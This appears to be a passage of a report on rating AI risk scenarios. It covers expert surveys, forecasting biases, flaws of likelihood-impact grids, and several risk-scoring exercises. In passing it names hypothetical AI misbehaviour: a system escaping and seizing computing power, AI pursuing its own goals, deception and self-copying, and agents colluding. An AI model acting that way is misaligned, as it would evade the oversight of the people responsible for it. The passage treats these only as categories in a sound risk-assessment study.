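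The experts mostly expected performance to follow the slowing or continuing trajectories. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some thought even superintelligence was possible by 2030. They disagreed considerably and had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to dismiss any of the four trajectories and that likelihoods were difficult to assign.

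Having too little evidence to discount a future is a weak standard, because a trajectory with a probability of 3 percent could meet it as easily as one with 60 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarises the OECD scenarios, states that progress could plausibly range from stagnation to systems that exceed human cognitive performance. Readers could easily take the two ends of that range to be as likely as the middle. Yet the experts' expectations suggest that the middle is more likely, so the OECD paper contains a rough likelihood judgement even though it assigns no probabilities. Nine selected experts are too few to turn that judgement into percentages by counting how many hold each view.

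The four trajectories also don't meet the requirements for probabilities as they stand. Hobbs and colleagues say that the trajectories don't cover every possible outcome. They also point out that progress could stay rapid until 2027 and then plateau, which would combine two trajectories. Anyone who wanted probabilities would first need a rule for assigning every possible outcome to exactly one trajectory.

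### Probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, uses a rule of that kind. It describes three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030 and asks which will be the best overall match. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three levels as follows.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
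|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar-cell technology | Autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days |
| Software | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
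| Physical tasks | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do the dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can | Robots can help in any home or factory in the world |

A capability counts only if an AI system can provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but businesses need not have adopted it. A world with highly capable software and clumsy robots would match different columns in different rows, so respondents have to choose the column that fits best overall. Progress slower than the slow description counts as slow, and progress beyond the rapid description counts as rapid, so the three options are mutually exclusive and cover every case. A probability of 14 percent for "rapid" is therefore the probability that the right-hand column fits best, not that everything in it comes true.

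The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. These are their average probabilities, in percent.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6 | 47.4 | 14.0 |
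| Superforecasters | 45.0 | 42.4 | 12.6 |
| General public | 40.8 | 41.0 | 18.1 |

According to the online summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), AI experts put the combined probability of moderate and rapid progress at 62 percent, which leaves 38 percent for slow progress. All four groups surveyed considered the rapid scenario the least likely.

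The averages don't show how widely respondents disagreed. The middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario between 16.5 and 60 percent. Only 52 AI experts took part, and the authors contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds to get their sample, so the people who agreed to spend a working day on the survey may not be typical. The authors reweighted only the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and region.

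Averages have the advantage of adding up to 1 if every respondent's probabilities do, whereas medians may not. If three experts each give a different scenario 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the median for every scenario is 0.1, and the medians add up to only 0.3.

The Institute had already used the three scenarios in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys a large group of experts. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel's first results in 2025, reported that the experts saw a 28 percent chance of slow progress and a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel's members would pick each scenario at the end of 2030. The Institute corrected its wording after a reader objected. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert thinks 23 percent of the panel will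 consider the rapid scenario the closest match.

The correction matters because an expected share of votes is not a probability. An expert could be certain that the panel will split 28, 49 and 23 percent between slow, moderate and rapid. That expert would expect "rapid" to get 23 percent of the votes but would give it no chance of getting the most. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that a panel would judge each scenario the best match, so their 14 percent and LEAP's 23 percent measure different things. The drop from 23 to 14 percent is not evidence that experts have become more sceptical.

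*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026, LEAP members expected AI to have a somewhat greater impact on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. During that survey, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reported that a new system could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person about three hours. The previous best was one and a half hours. A plateau at the level of late 2025 now looks less plausible than it did when the OECD authors finished their analysis, although progress could still stall at a higher level.

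The Institute also uses the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a probability of 2 percent that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. Suppose an expert accepts both figures, would say 4 percent for moderate progress, and gives the three scenarios probabilities of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The overall risk must then be

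0.4 × 2% + 0.45 × 4% + 0.15 × 10% = 4.1%

If the same expert had put the overall risk at 12 percent, at least one of the answers would have to be wrong. Ratings from 1 to 5 don't allow this check.

### Why detailed futures seem too likely

A vivid, detailed scenario is usually easier to believe than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and social justice, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

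Some critics replied that the students might have understood "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Another experiment avoids that problem. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professionals how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A different group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Nobody saw both versions, so nobody could have misread one by comparing it with the other. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

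Experts who rate AI scenarios one at a time are in much the same position as those forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a dispute over detailed narratives such as *AI 2027*, which traces a path from current systems to AI that improves itself. Supporters value the detail because critics have to name the step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a story can be implausible even when each of its steps is plausible. They are right on that point. If a story has five steps and each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

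Even if a particular story is improbable, its outcome may not be, since the world may reach the same outcome by other routes. Critics can also err by estimating each step as though the earlier ones had not happened. For example, automated AI research may be improbable today but very probable once AI systems can do several weeks of programming without help.

People also overestimate likelihoods when someone splits a future into several versions. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked one group of students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58 percent. Other students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and their average answers added up to 73 percent. Both groups were judging the same deaths, but naming heart disease and cancer brought to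 mind cases that students had overlooked when they thought only about "natural causes".

Tversky and Koehler explained this by supposing that people judge how much support they can find for each description. If *s* is that support, the judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

When someone *unpacks* A into separate possibilities A₁ and A₂, the support for the parts is usually greater than the support people found for the whole:

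s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Scenario planning breaks futures into more detailed possibilities, which can raise the total probability people assign to them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock tested this effect by giving specialists scenario exercises about the futures of Canada and Japan. As the experts worked through more detailed possibilities, the probabilities they assigned added up to more than 1. Experts who drew on many different ideas were more prone to this than those who relied on one big theory, apparently because they found it easier to imagine how each story could come true. A planner could defend the exercises by saying that experts often dismiss unfamiliar futures too quickly and need a push in the other direction, but nothing in the method keeps that push from going too far.

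Describing one future in more detail than another could distort experts' ratings of how likely each is. For example, a team comparing a future with one dominant AI system to a future with many interacting systems might describe three routes to the dominant system, in which a laboratory pulls ahead, a government merges its national laboratories, or a system escapes and seizes computing power. If the team describes the many-systems future in a single sentence, experts will probably overrate the likelihood of the dominant-system future.

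### Correcting for the biases

The obvious correction is to make the scenario probabilities add up to 1. Karger and colleagues checked whether each participant's did, and whether their forecasts for individual scenarios were consistent with their overall forecasts. They asked participants to reconsider any inconsistencies, but the revisions changed the group results only slightly.

Dividing each estimate by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1 but does not remove the bias. Suppose experts would give the single-agent and many-systems futures 0.5 each. After reading the three routes to a dominant system, they give each route 0.25, for a total of 0.75, and leave the many-systems future at 0.5. Dividing by the total of 1.25 gives the single-agent future 0.6 and the many-systems future 0.4, so the single-agent future is still 0.1 above the experts' original rating.

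Planners therefore have to deal with the bias before they do the arithmetic. They can ask experts for the probability of each broad future first and show them the detailed stories afterwards. If they do unpack one future, they should unpack the others to the same depth. They could also give one group the broad descriptions and another the detailed ones. The difference between the groups' ratings would show how much the detail had affected them.

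Asking for counts instead of percentages can also help people avoid rating a specific outcome as more likely than a broader one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey of men, and 65 percent of them gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When they asked other students how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 percent made this mistake. A planner can likewise ask an expert to imagine 100 ways the next decade could go and say how many end with one dominant system, then in how many of those a laboratory's system became dominant by improving itself. The expert will find it hard to give a larger number for the second answer.

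## Rating impact and putting both scores on one grid

Two experts can agree on everything that would happen in a scenario and still give it different impact ratings. To make the ratings comparable, planners have to specify whose harm counts, over what period, compared with what baseline, and whether benefits offset harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI and had difficulty with all four points.

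Their severity scale covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial losses, environmental damage and damage to democracy. It had no column for harm to animals or AI systems, yet one of the 24 risks concerned the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. For this risk, the authors told experts to adapt the human rights column. The experts found this difficult, and the authors left the resulting ratings out of their main charts.

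The experts rated harm over the five years to September 2030. Planners who set a period also need to say whether raters should add up the losses across it. One expert thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year, even with sensible precautions. Five years at $20 billion would total $100 billion, where the study's top level, "catastrophic", begins. An expert who considered each year separately would give the same losses a lower rating.

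Another expert asked what baseline to measure harm against. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. Those deaths look like harm from the formula if the alternative is an accurate blood test for everyone. But if the patients' insurance wouldn't pay for the test, the formula may have done them little harm.

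The scale also counted harms without subtracting benefits. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who objected to this. If 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 a year lose a year's work to AI, their combined loss is $10 million, ten times the threshold for "substantial" harm, even if everyone else is better off. Planners could ask for a net rating instead, but a rating near zero could mean either that little changes or that enormous gains offset enormous losses. Separate ratings for benefit and harm distinguish these two futures.

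### Three ways to score severity

Asking experts to score severity from 1 to 5 without defining the numbers is the quickest method, but they then supply their own definitions. One may give a 4 to a recession while another reserves it for a war. Saeri and colleagues instead tied each level to thresholds. The thresholds for three of the ten areas were roughly as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
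|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
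| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Thresholds like these also commit planners to treating certain amounts of different harms as equally bad. Level 4 begins at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which equates one death with $1 million. At Level 5, which begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, the equivalent is $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level may not represent equal severity across areas, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

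The money column also has a gap. A loss of $50 billion, for example, is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5. The gap appeared when the threshold for a catastrophe was raised from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year.

The third method scores each area of harm separately. Suppose a dominant AI system leaves everyone alive but puts one company in permanent control of the world. That future might score 1 for physical harm and 5 for harm to democracy, while a future with some fatal accidents and some voter suppression might score 3 for both. The averages are equal, although few people would call the two futures equally bad. Separate scores show the difference, but planners still have to weight the areas before they can rank the futures. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave one set of answers for each risk, covering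 all ten areas together, so one expert may have been thinking mainly of deaths and another of money.

### Likelihood times impact

Once planners have both scores for each future, they can plot them on a *likelihood-impact grid*, or risk matrix, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. They usually colour the corner where both scores are high red and the opposite corner green. Many also multiply the scores, so that a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4 make 8. The idea behind this is expected harm:

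expected harm = probability × harm if it happens

The formula works for probabilities and amounts of harm. But each score from 1 to 5 covers a wide range, so multiplying the scores can give a very different ranking from multiplying the quantities themselves.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed these grids mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. They can give very different risks the same rating or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Both errors occur in the invented example below, which uses the study's thresholds for deaths and five equal bands for likelihood (1 for up to 20 percent, 2 for 20 to 40 percent, and so on).

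| Future | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 200 | 44 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 38% | 900,000 | 342,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 18% | 900,000 | 162,000 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A and B fall in the same cell, although B has nearly 8,000 times as many expected deaths. C scores half as much as A, although it has more than 3,600 times as many expected deaths. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) cites Cox's example of such a reversal, which involves fuel leaks and the grid in an American military standard.

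Planners can limit these errors by making each step on both scales stand for a tenfold increase. Two futures in the same cell then differ in expected harm by a factor of 100 at most. With such scales, planners should add the scores instead of multiplying them, because

log(probability × harm) = log(probability) + log(harm)

A future with scores of 1 and 5 would then have about the same expected harm as a future with scores of 3 and 3, since both pairs add up to 6. Multiplying the scores would give 5 for the first future and 9 for the second.

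Cox writes that a grid can be "worse than useless" for hazards that are less likely the more severe they are, because people who rely on it may do worse than if they had chosen at random. Suppose a team scores likelihood and impact from 0 to 1 and calls anything below 0.5 "low". A future with 0.4 for each has an expected harm of 0.16, but it is low on both scales and gets the lowest priority. Futures with 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.6 and 0.2, have an expected harm of only 0.12, but each is high on one scale and gets medium priority. The team would therefore deal with the two smaller risks first. More severe AI futures may well be less likely too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, experts considered rapid progress the least likely of three scenarios but associated it with a much higher risk of catastrophe than slow progress.

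Cox also proved a theorem about when a grid's ranking can agree with the quantitative one, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for non-specialists. It implies that no cell in the lowest likelihood band can be red if every red future is to have greater expected harm than every green one. That band reaches down to zero, so every cell in it includes futures with almost no expected harm. On the grid in the example above, a future with a 15 percent probability of killing millions could therefore never get top priority.

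### Extinction on a capped scale

An impact scale with a top level has another weakness. A disaster that kills 1.1 million people and one that kills all 8 billion would both score 5 on Saeri and colleagues' scale. Suppose one future has a 10 percent probability of the smaller disaster and another has a 1 percent probability of extinction, with negligible harm otherwise. Their average severity scores are

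0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for the smaller disaster

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 for extinction

The first future looks worse, even though it has 110,000 expected deaths and the second has about 80 million. A death toll also leaves out all the later generations that extinction would prevent. Adding a sixth level for extinction would hardly help, because it would raise the second future's average only to 1.05. Planners who care about extinction should ask for its probability separately and keep it out of the average.

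### When a grid is good enough

Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends grids as a way to focus a workshop, present complicated information and get people talking. He says the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In another article, Talbot largely agrees with the critics' findings but objects that they study the grid separately from the information people put into it. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't show how people use the drug.

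Talbot's defence works when a team uses the grid to decide what to discuss or investigate next and keeps the estimates behind the scores. The team can then correct a misplaced future when it looks more closely. It should still check a few futures from the green corner, because the most serious one may be there, as in the example with scores of 0.4.

The defence fails when the colour determines the decision. Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people also use grids to justify proposals and to show that a safety measure has worked. On the grid with five equal bands, a measure that cut a future's probability from 21 to 19 percent would move it down a band, while one that cut it from 39 to 21 percent would appear to achieve nothing. Cox concludes that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively based on a grid's categories. He also found little rigorous research on whether grids improve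 decisions, so the case for their value in workshops rests mostly on practitioners' experience.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues avoided some of the grid's problems by asking experts for probabilities. For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across the five severity levels. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no additional AI-specific precautions, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

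The first round took place in September 2025, and the two rounds of revision followed in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The 24 risks ranged from loss of privacy to weapons. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk varied from 34 to 163.

Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, only five remained above 10 percent, though all 24 remained at 5 percent or more. Here are the averages for five of the risks.

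| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm, at 12 percent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 percent, were the other two that stayed above 10 percent with mitigations.

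The authors described the mitigations only briefly because they feared that details such as a percentage of national income would sway the answers. Different experts may therefore have imagined different policies, so nobody can attribute the fall from 21.5 to 12 percent to any particular one. Competition had one of the largest falls, but the authors cannot tell whether experts thought it was easier to reduce or whether its high starting point left more room to fall.

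The research group behind the study, MIT FutureTech, also turned the answers into a chart with likelihood and severity axes. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, one axis shows the average severity level and the other the probability of harm at level 3 or above. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the probabilities of the five levels, the two scores are

average severity = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

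likelihood = *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅

For a risk with probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent, the average severity is 2.55 and the likelihood is 50 percent. Both scores come from the same five probabilities. The average severity already takes likelihood into account, so multiplying the two scores would count likelihood twice.

The chart can also make a catastrophic risk look less urgent than a moderate one. Suppose one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, and another has an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have an average severity of 3, but the first would appear higher on the chart because its likelihood is 100 percent rather than 50 percent. Yet the first would kill fewer than 100 people, while the second might kill millions. In the study's own results, dangerous capabilities and competition have the same average severity, 3.49, even though their probabilities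 of catastrophe differ by about five percentage points.

### One agent or many in the ratings

A government deciding whether to prepare for one dominant AI system or many interacting ones might look first at three of the 24 risks.

*Dangerous capabilities* covers AI systems able to cause mass harm, for example through deception, cyberattacks or copying themselves, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or accident. *AI pursuing its own goals* covers systems that act against the goals or values of people, especially their designers and users. *Multi-agent risks* arise when AI systems interact, and include conflict, collusion and failures that spread from one system to the next. With mitigations, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 12 percent for dangerous capabilities, 9 percent for AI pursuing its own goals, and somewhere between 5 and 10 percent for multi-agent risks.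 Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe risks under business as usual. More than 100 experts claimed expertise in each of the three areas.

The risk categories don't correspond to the single-agent and many-systems futures, so these figures don't show that a single-agent future is more dangerous. One expert who rated the risk of AI pursuing its own goals gave less extreme ratings because they expected a growing number of narrow systems, each pursuing a limited goal such as maximising profit, rather than a single superintelligence within five years. Those ratings are about a many-systems future, but they count towards a risk that many readers would associate with one powerful system.

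Another expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate one. If several agents carried out a cyberattack together, an expert with this view would count the damage under cyberattacks and so rate multi-agent risks lower. Dangerous capabilities could cause harm in either future.

The ratings also combine how likely each future is with how dangerous it would be. Suppose a single-agent future has a probability of 20 percent and a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, while a many-systems future has a probability of 80 percent and a 10 percent chance. Each contributes 8 percentage points to the overall risk:

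0.2 × 40% = 0.8 × 10% = 8%

An expert asked only for overall risk would rate the two futures equally, even though the first is four times as dangerous if it happens. To compare how dangerous the futures are, planners would have to ask how likely a catastrophe is if one system gains decisive influence, and how likely it is if none does.

### Who answered, and what the high figures mean

The experts came from 37 countries, but 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Each needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited through the two recruitment channels that could be tracked, 163 completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Each expert rated only familiar risks, which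 may have raised the figures further, though people who don't understand a risk are poorly placed to rate it.

The panel specialised in AI risk and had no record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that in earlier tournaments, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Estimates from those tournaments for AI catastrophes by 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but covered only disasters that killed at least 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but a platform forecast of 2 percent would meet that standard where their experts gave 20.

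Averages can also hide wide disagreement. If eight experts gave a catastrophe a probability of 2 percent and two gave it 50 percent, the average would be 11.6 percent, and the risk would count among those above 10 percent. In the study, experts disagreed most about the probabilities of extreme outcomes. Some averages are also uncertain. The average for false information was 12.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.9 to 18.1 percent. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent with mitigations.

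The word "catastrophic" can also make the risks sound deadlier than the results show. An expert could give a risk a high probability of catastrophe because of financial losses alone, and $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. The survey did not separate purely financial losses from disasters with a million deaths.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that most established risk-governance frameworks would class a 10 percent probability of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The frameworks it cites are for dam safety, where engineers can draw on inspections and past failures. The AI figures are averages of expert opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. A government might still act on a much lower figure, since even a 1 percent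 chance of a million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths.

Nor can readers simply combine the 18 probabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent probability of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

But the risks overlap. If an AI system helped someone build a biological weapon, the result could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe on the list came from the same few events, the probability of at least one could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they caution that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Future surveys could estimate that probability by asking each expert how likely AI is to cause at least one catastrophe of any kind.

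## How emerging-technology risks have been rated in practice

The study of 272 experts collected probability estimates, but many organisations rate new technologies with rougher scores. Four of their exercises show how much the scoring rule can affect the result. They cover bioengineering, crime that uses AI, disruptions that could affect Canada, and national emergencies in the United Kingdom.

### One score for three qualities

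In a horizon scan, experts look for little-noticed developments that could matter a great deal. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) reports a scan with 27 participants from Britain and the United States. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports another with 38 participants from six continents, half of them new.

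Both teams followed much the same steps. Participants proposed two to five issues each, and the organisers merged duplicates. Everyone then privately gave each issue a score of up to 1,000 for its "suitability", a mixture of plausibility, novelty and potential impact. At a workshop, participants discussed the highest-scoring issues one at a time and privately scored them again. The 2017 list shrank from 70 issues to 34 and then 20, and the 2020 list from 83 to 41 and then 20.

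Some people use the top of a scale freely and others hardly at all, so both teams converted each participant's scores to z-scores before averaging them:

z = (score − participant's average score) / participant's standard deviation

If one expert scores three issues 900, 800 and 700 and another scores them 300, 200 and 100, both experts' z-scores are 1, 0 and −1. This stops generous scorers from dominating the average, but it also hides a real difference if the first expert does consider all three issues more important. Each participant's z-scores average zero in every scan, so they can't show whether experts found the issues of 2020 more serious than those of 2017.

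Combining three qualities in one score loses more information. Suppose an expert rates each quality out of 10 and takes the average. A serious, well-known danger might get 9 for plausibility, 9 for impact and 0 for novelty, while a moderate, little-known one might get 6 for each. Both average 6, although a government should probably prepare for the first and investigate the second. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for separate scores but decided that doing so would burden participants for little benefit. They also wanted to keep the method close to the one used in 2017.

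A danger may therefore be missing from the final list because experts thought everyone already knew about it. If a team scanned AI risks this way, the risk of a single dominant system might lose points because it is familiar from science fiction, while an obscure way for many systems to fail together would gain points.

Wintle and colleagues note that a topic as broad as "regulation of bioengineering" typically scores higher than a specific issue because it includes many specific issues. They sent participants one example worded at five levels of detail and asked for proposals at the middle level.

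Neither team published its 20 issues in rank order. Kemp and colleagues thought a ranking would suggest false precision, so they grouped the issues by when they would matter most. They placed crops for changing climates within five years, genetic methods of controlling farm pests at five to ten years, and replacement organs from pigs beyond ten.

The selection changed substantially after discussion. In 2020, 11 of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation changed people's views. But only 25 of the 38 participants attended the workshop, so some of the change may be due to who was absent. Comparing the two rounds for those 25 alone would separate the two effects, though it wouldn't show that the second scores were better.

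Kemp and colleagues also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, because most forecasting methods are poor at identifying unlikely events with large effects. Four of the pair's nine proposals reached the final list, compared with roughly 16 of the other 74. Nine proposals are too few to rule out luck, but the result suggests that ordinary participants may hold back unusual ideas that the group would accept.

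### Achievability instead of likelihood

It is hard to rate the likelihood of a crime because criminals choose what to do and adapt when defences improve. University College London (UCL) left likelihood out of the ratings at a two-day workshop on AI-enabled crime in February 2019. The 31 delegates included 14 academics, 10 people from the public sector and 7 from business. Working in small groups, they rated possible crimes on four scales:

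- *Harm* to victims or society, assuming that the crime succeeds.
- *Criminal profit*, which includes aims such as terror or a ruined reputation as well as money.
- *Achievability*, or how feasible the crime is given the technology, data and skill it requires.
- *Difficulty of defeat*, or how hard it is to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable.

For each scale, a group placed the crimes on a grid of seven columns with 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 spaces. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3. The top column had only one space, so groups had to separate the extreme cases from the rest. A +3 means only that a group rated the crime the worst in its batch, so one crime would get +3 even if all of them were trivial.

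The organisers merged similar crimes, which left 18, and averaged the groups' scores. They adjusted the four scales to have the same mean and spread, then combined them:

threat = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum stands in for the likelihood that an attempt would succeed, and the second measures impact. If one crime has sums of 2.0 and 0.5 and another has 0.8 for both, the formula ranks the second crime higher, by 0.8 to 0.5. Adding the sums would rank the first higher, by 2.5 to 1.6. Under the formula, a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and harmful.

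Using the smaller of the two sums as the score suits a police force looking for threats that are both practical and serious, but it could badly mislead anyone planning for catastrophes. Once the first sum is the smaller one, extra harm doesn't change the score. A barely achievable attack that would kill a thousand people scores the same as an equally difficult one that would kill a million.

Within each sum, a high score can make up for a low one. Delegates thought that barriers and traffic restrictions would work against driverless vehicles used as weapons, as they do against vehicles with drivers. But they rated such attacks as highly achievable and harmful, and the crime finished among the top six. If the organisers had taken the lowest of the four scores instead of adding them, the crime's low score for difficulty of defeat would have counted against it much more.

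Achievability also leaves out motive. A crime can be easy but still rare because few people want to commit it. Profit is a reason to commit a crime, so it arguably belongs with achievability, but the organisers added it to harm. When the criminal's aim is terror, the harm is also the profit, so the formula counts it twice.

Fake audio and video of real people ranked highest, with high scores on all four scales. The rest of the top six were driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each victim, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and fake news written by AI. Forged art and music ranked last. AI-assisted stalking also ranked low because it targets one person at a time, though the organisers did not consider it harmless to the victims.

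The ranking is best read as a record of what worried these delegates in early 2019. They looked up to 15 years ahead, but scores for achievability can go out of date much sooner. Forgery ranked last partly because AI could then do little more than imitate the broad style of famous painters. Image and music generators have since become far more capable, although a forger selling a painting at auction still has to produce a convincing physical object.

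### Trends on a likelihood scale

Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) returned to rating disruptions by likelihood and impact. Policy Horizons, the Canadian government's foresight centre, surveyed about 500 officials, stakeholders and foresight experts. They rated 35 possible disruptions from 1 to 5 on both measures and estimated when each disruption could occur, from one year ahead to ten or more. The centre averaged the answers and ranked the disruptions by their combined likelihood and impact.

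| Disruption | Rank by likelihood | Rank by impact | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Artificial intelligence runs wild | 10 | Outside the top 10 | 6 |
| World war breaks out | Outside the top 10 | 1 | Outside the top 10 |

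In the future that Policy Horizons called "Artificial intelligence runs wild", AI develops rapidly and spreads everywhere, society cannot keep up, and people don't widely understand where and how it is used. On average, respondents thought this could happen in six years, or around 2030. A respondent who went by the description could reasonably have said in 2024 that it was already happening. But the title suggests a system that has escaped human control, and some respondents may have imagined that instead. The average doesn't show how many people had each future in mind.

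The disruption described is a trend, like most of those that respondents considered most likely, such as downward social mobility. People can see that a trend has begun and give it a high likelihood score because they expect it to continue. A world war is a single event, which respondents could consider fairly unlikely while knowing how terrible it would be. Combining the likelihood and impact scores favoured the trends. Three of the ten disruptions with the highest impact dropped out of the combined top ten: world war, civil war in the United States, and a Canada where basic needs go unmet.

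Policy Horizons' staff added all three to a separate list of eight "underanticipated" disruptions, explaining that people sometimes consider a high-impact disruption improbable because it is too hard to imagine. This sensibly corrected the ranking, but it means the disruptions the report highlights reflect the staff's judgement as well as the survey.

The averages also hide disagreement about timing. Policy Horizons reports that the average estimate for every disruption was more than two years but less than ten, though some respondents may have expected one within two years or no sooner than ten.

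The survey dates from 2024. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI policy considerations* (2025) looks at AI more closely and presents ten insights about factors that could shape it.

### The reasonable worst case

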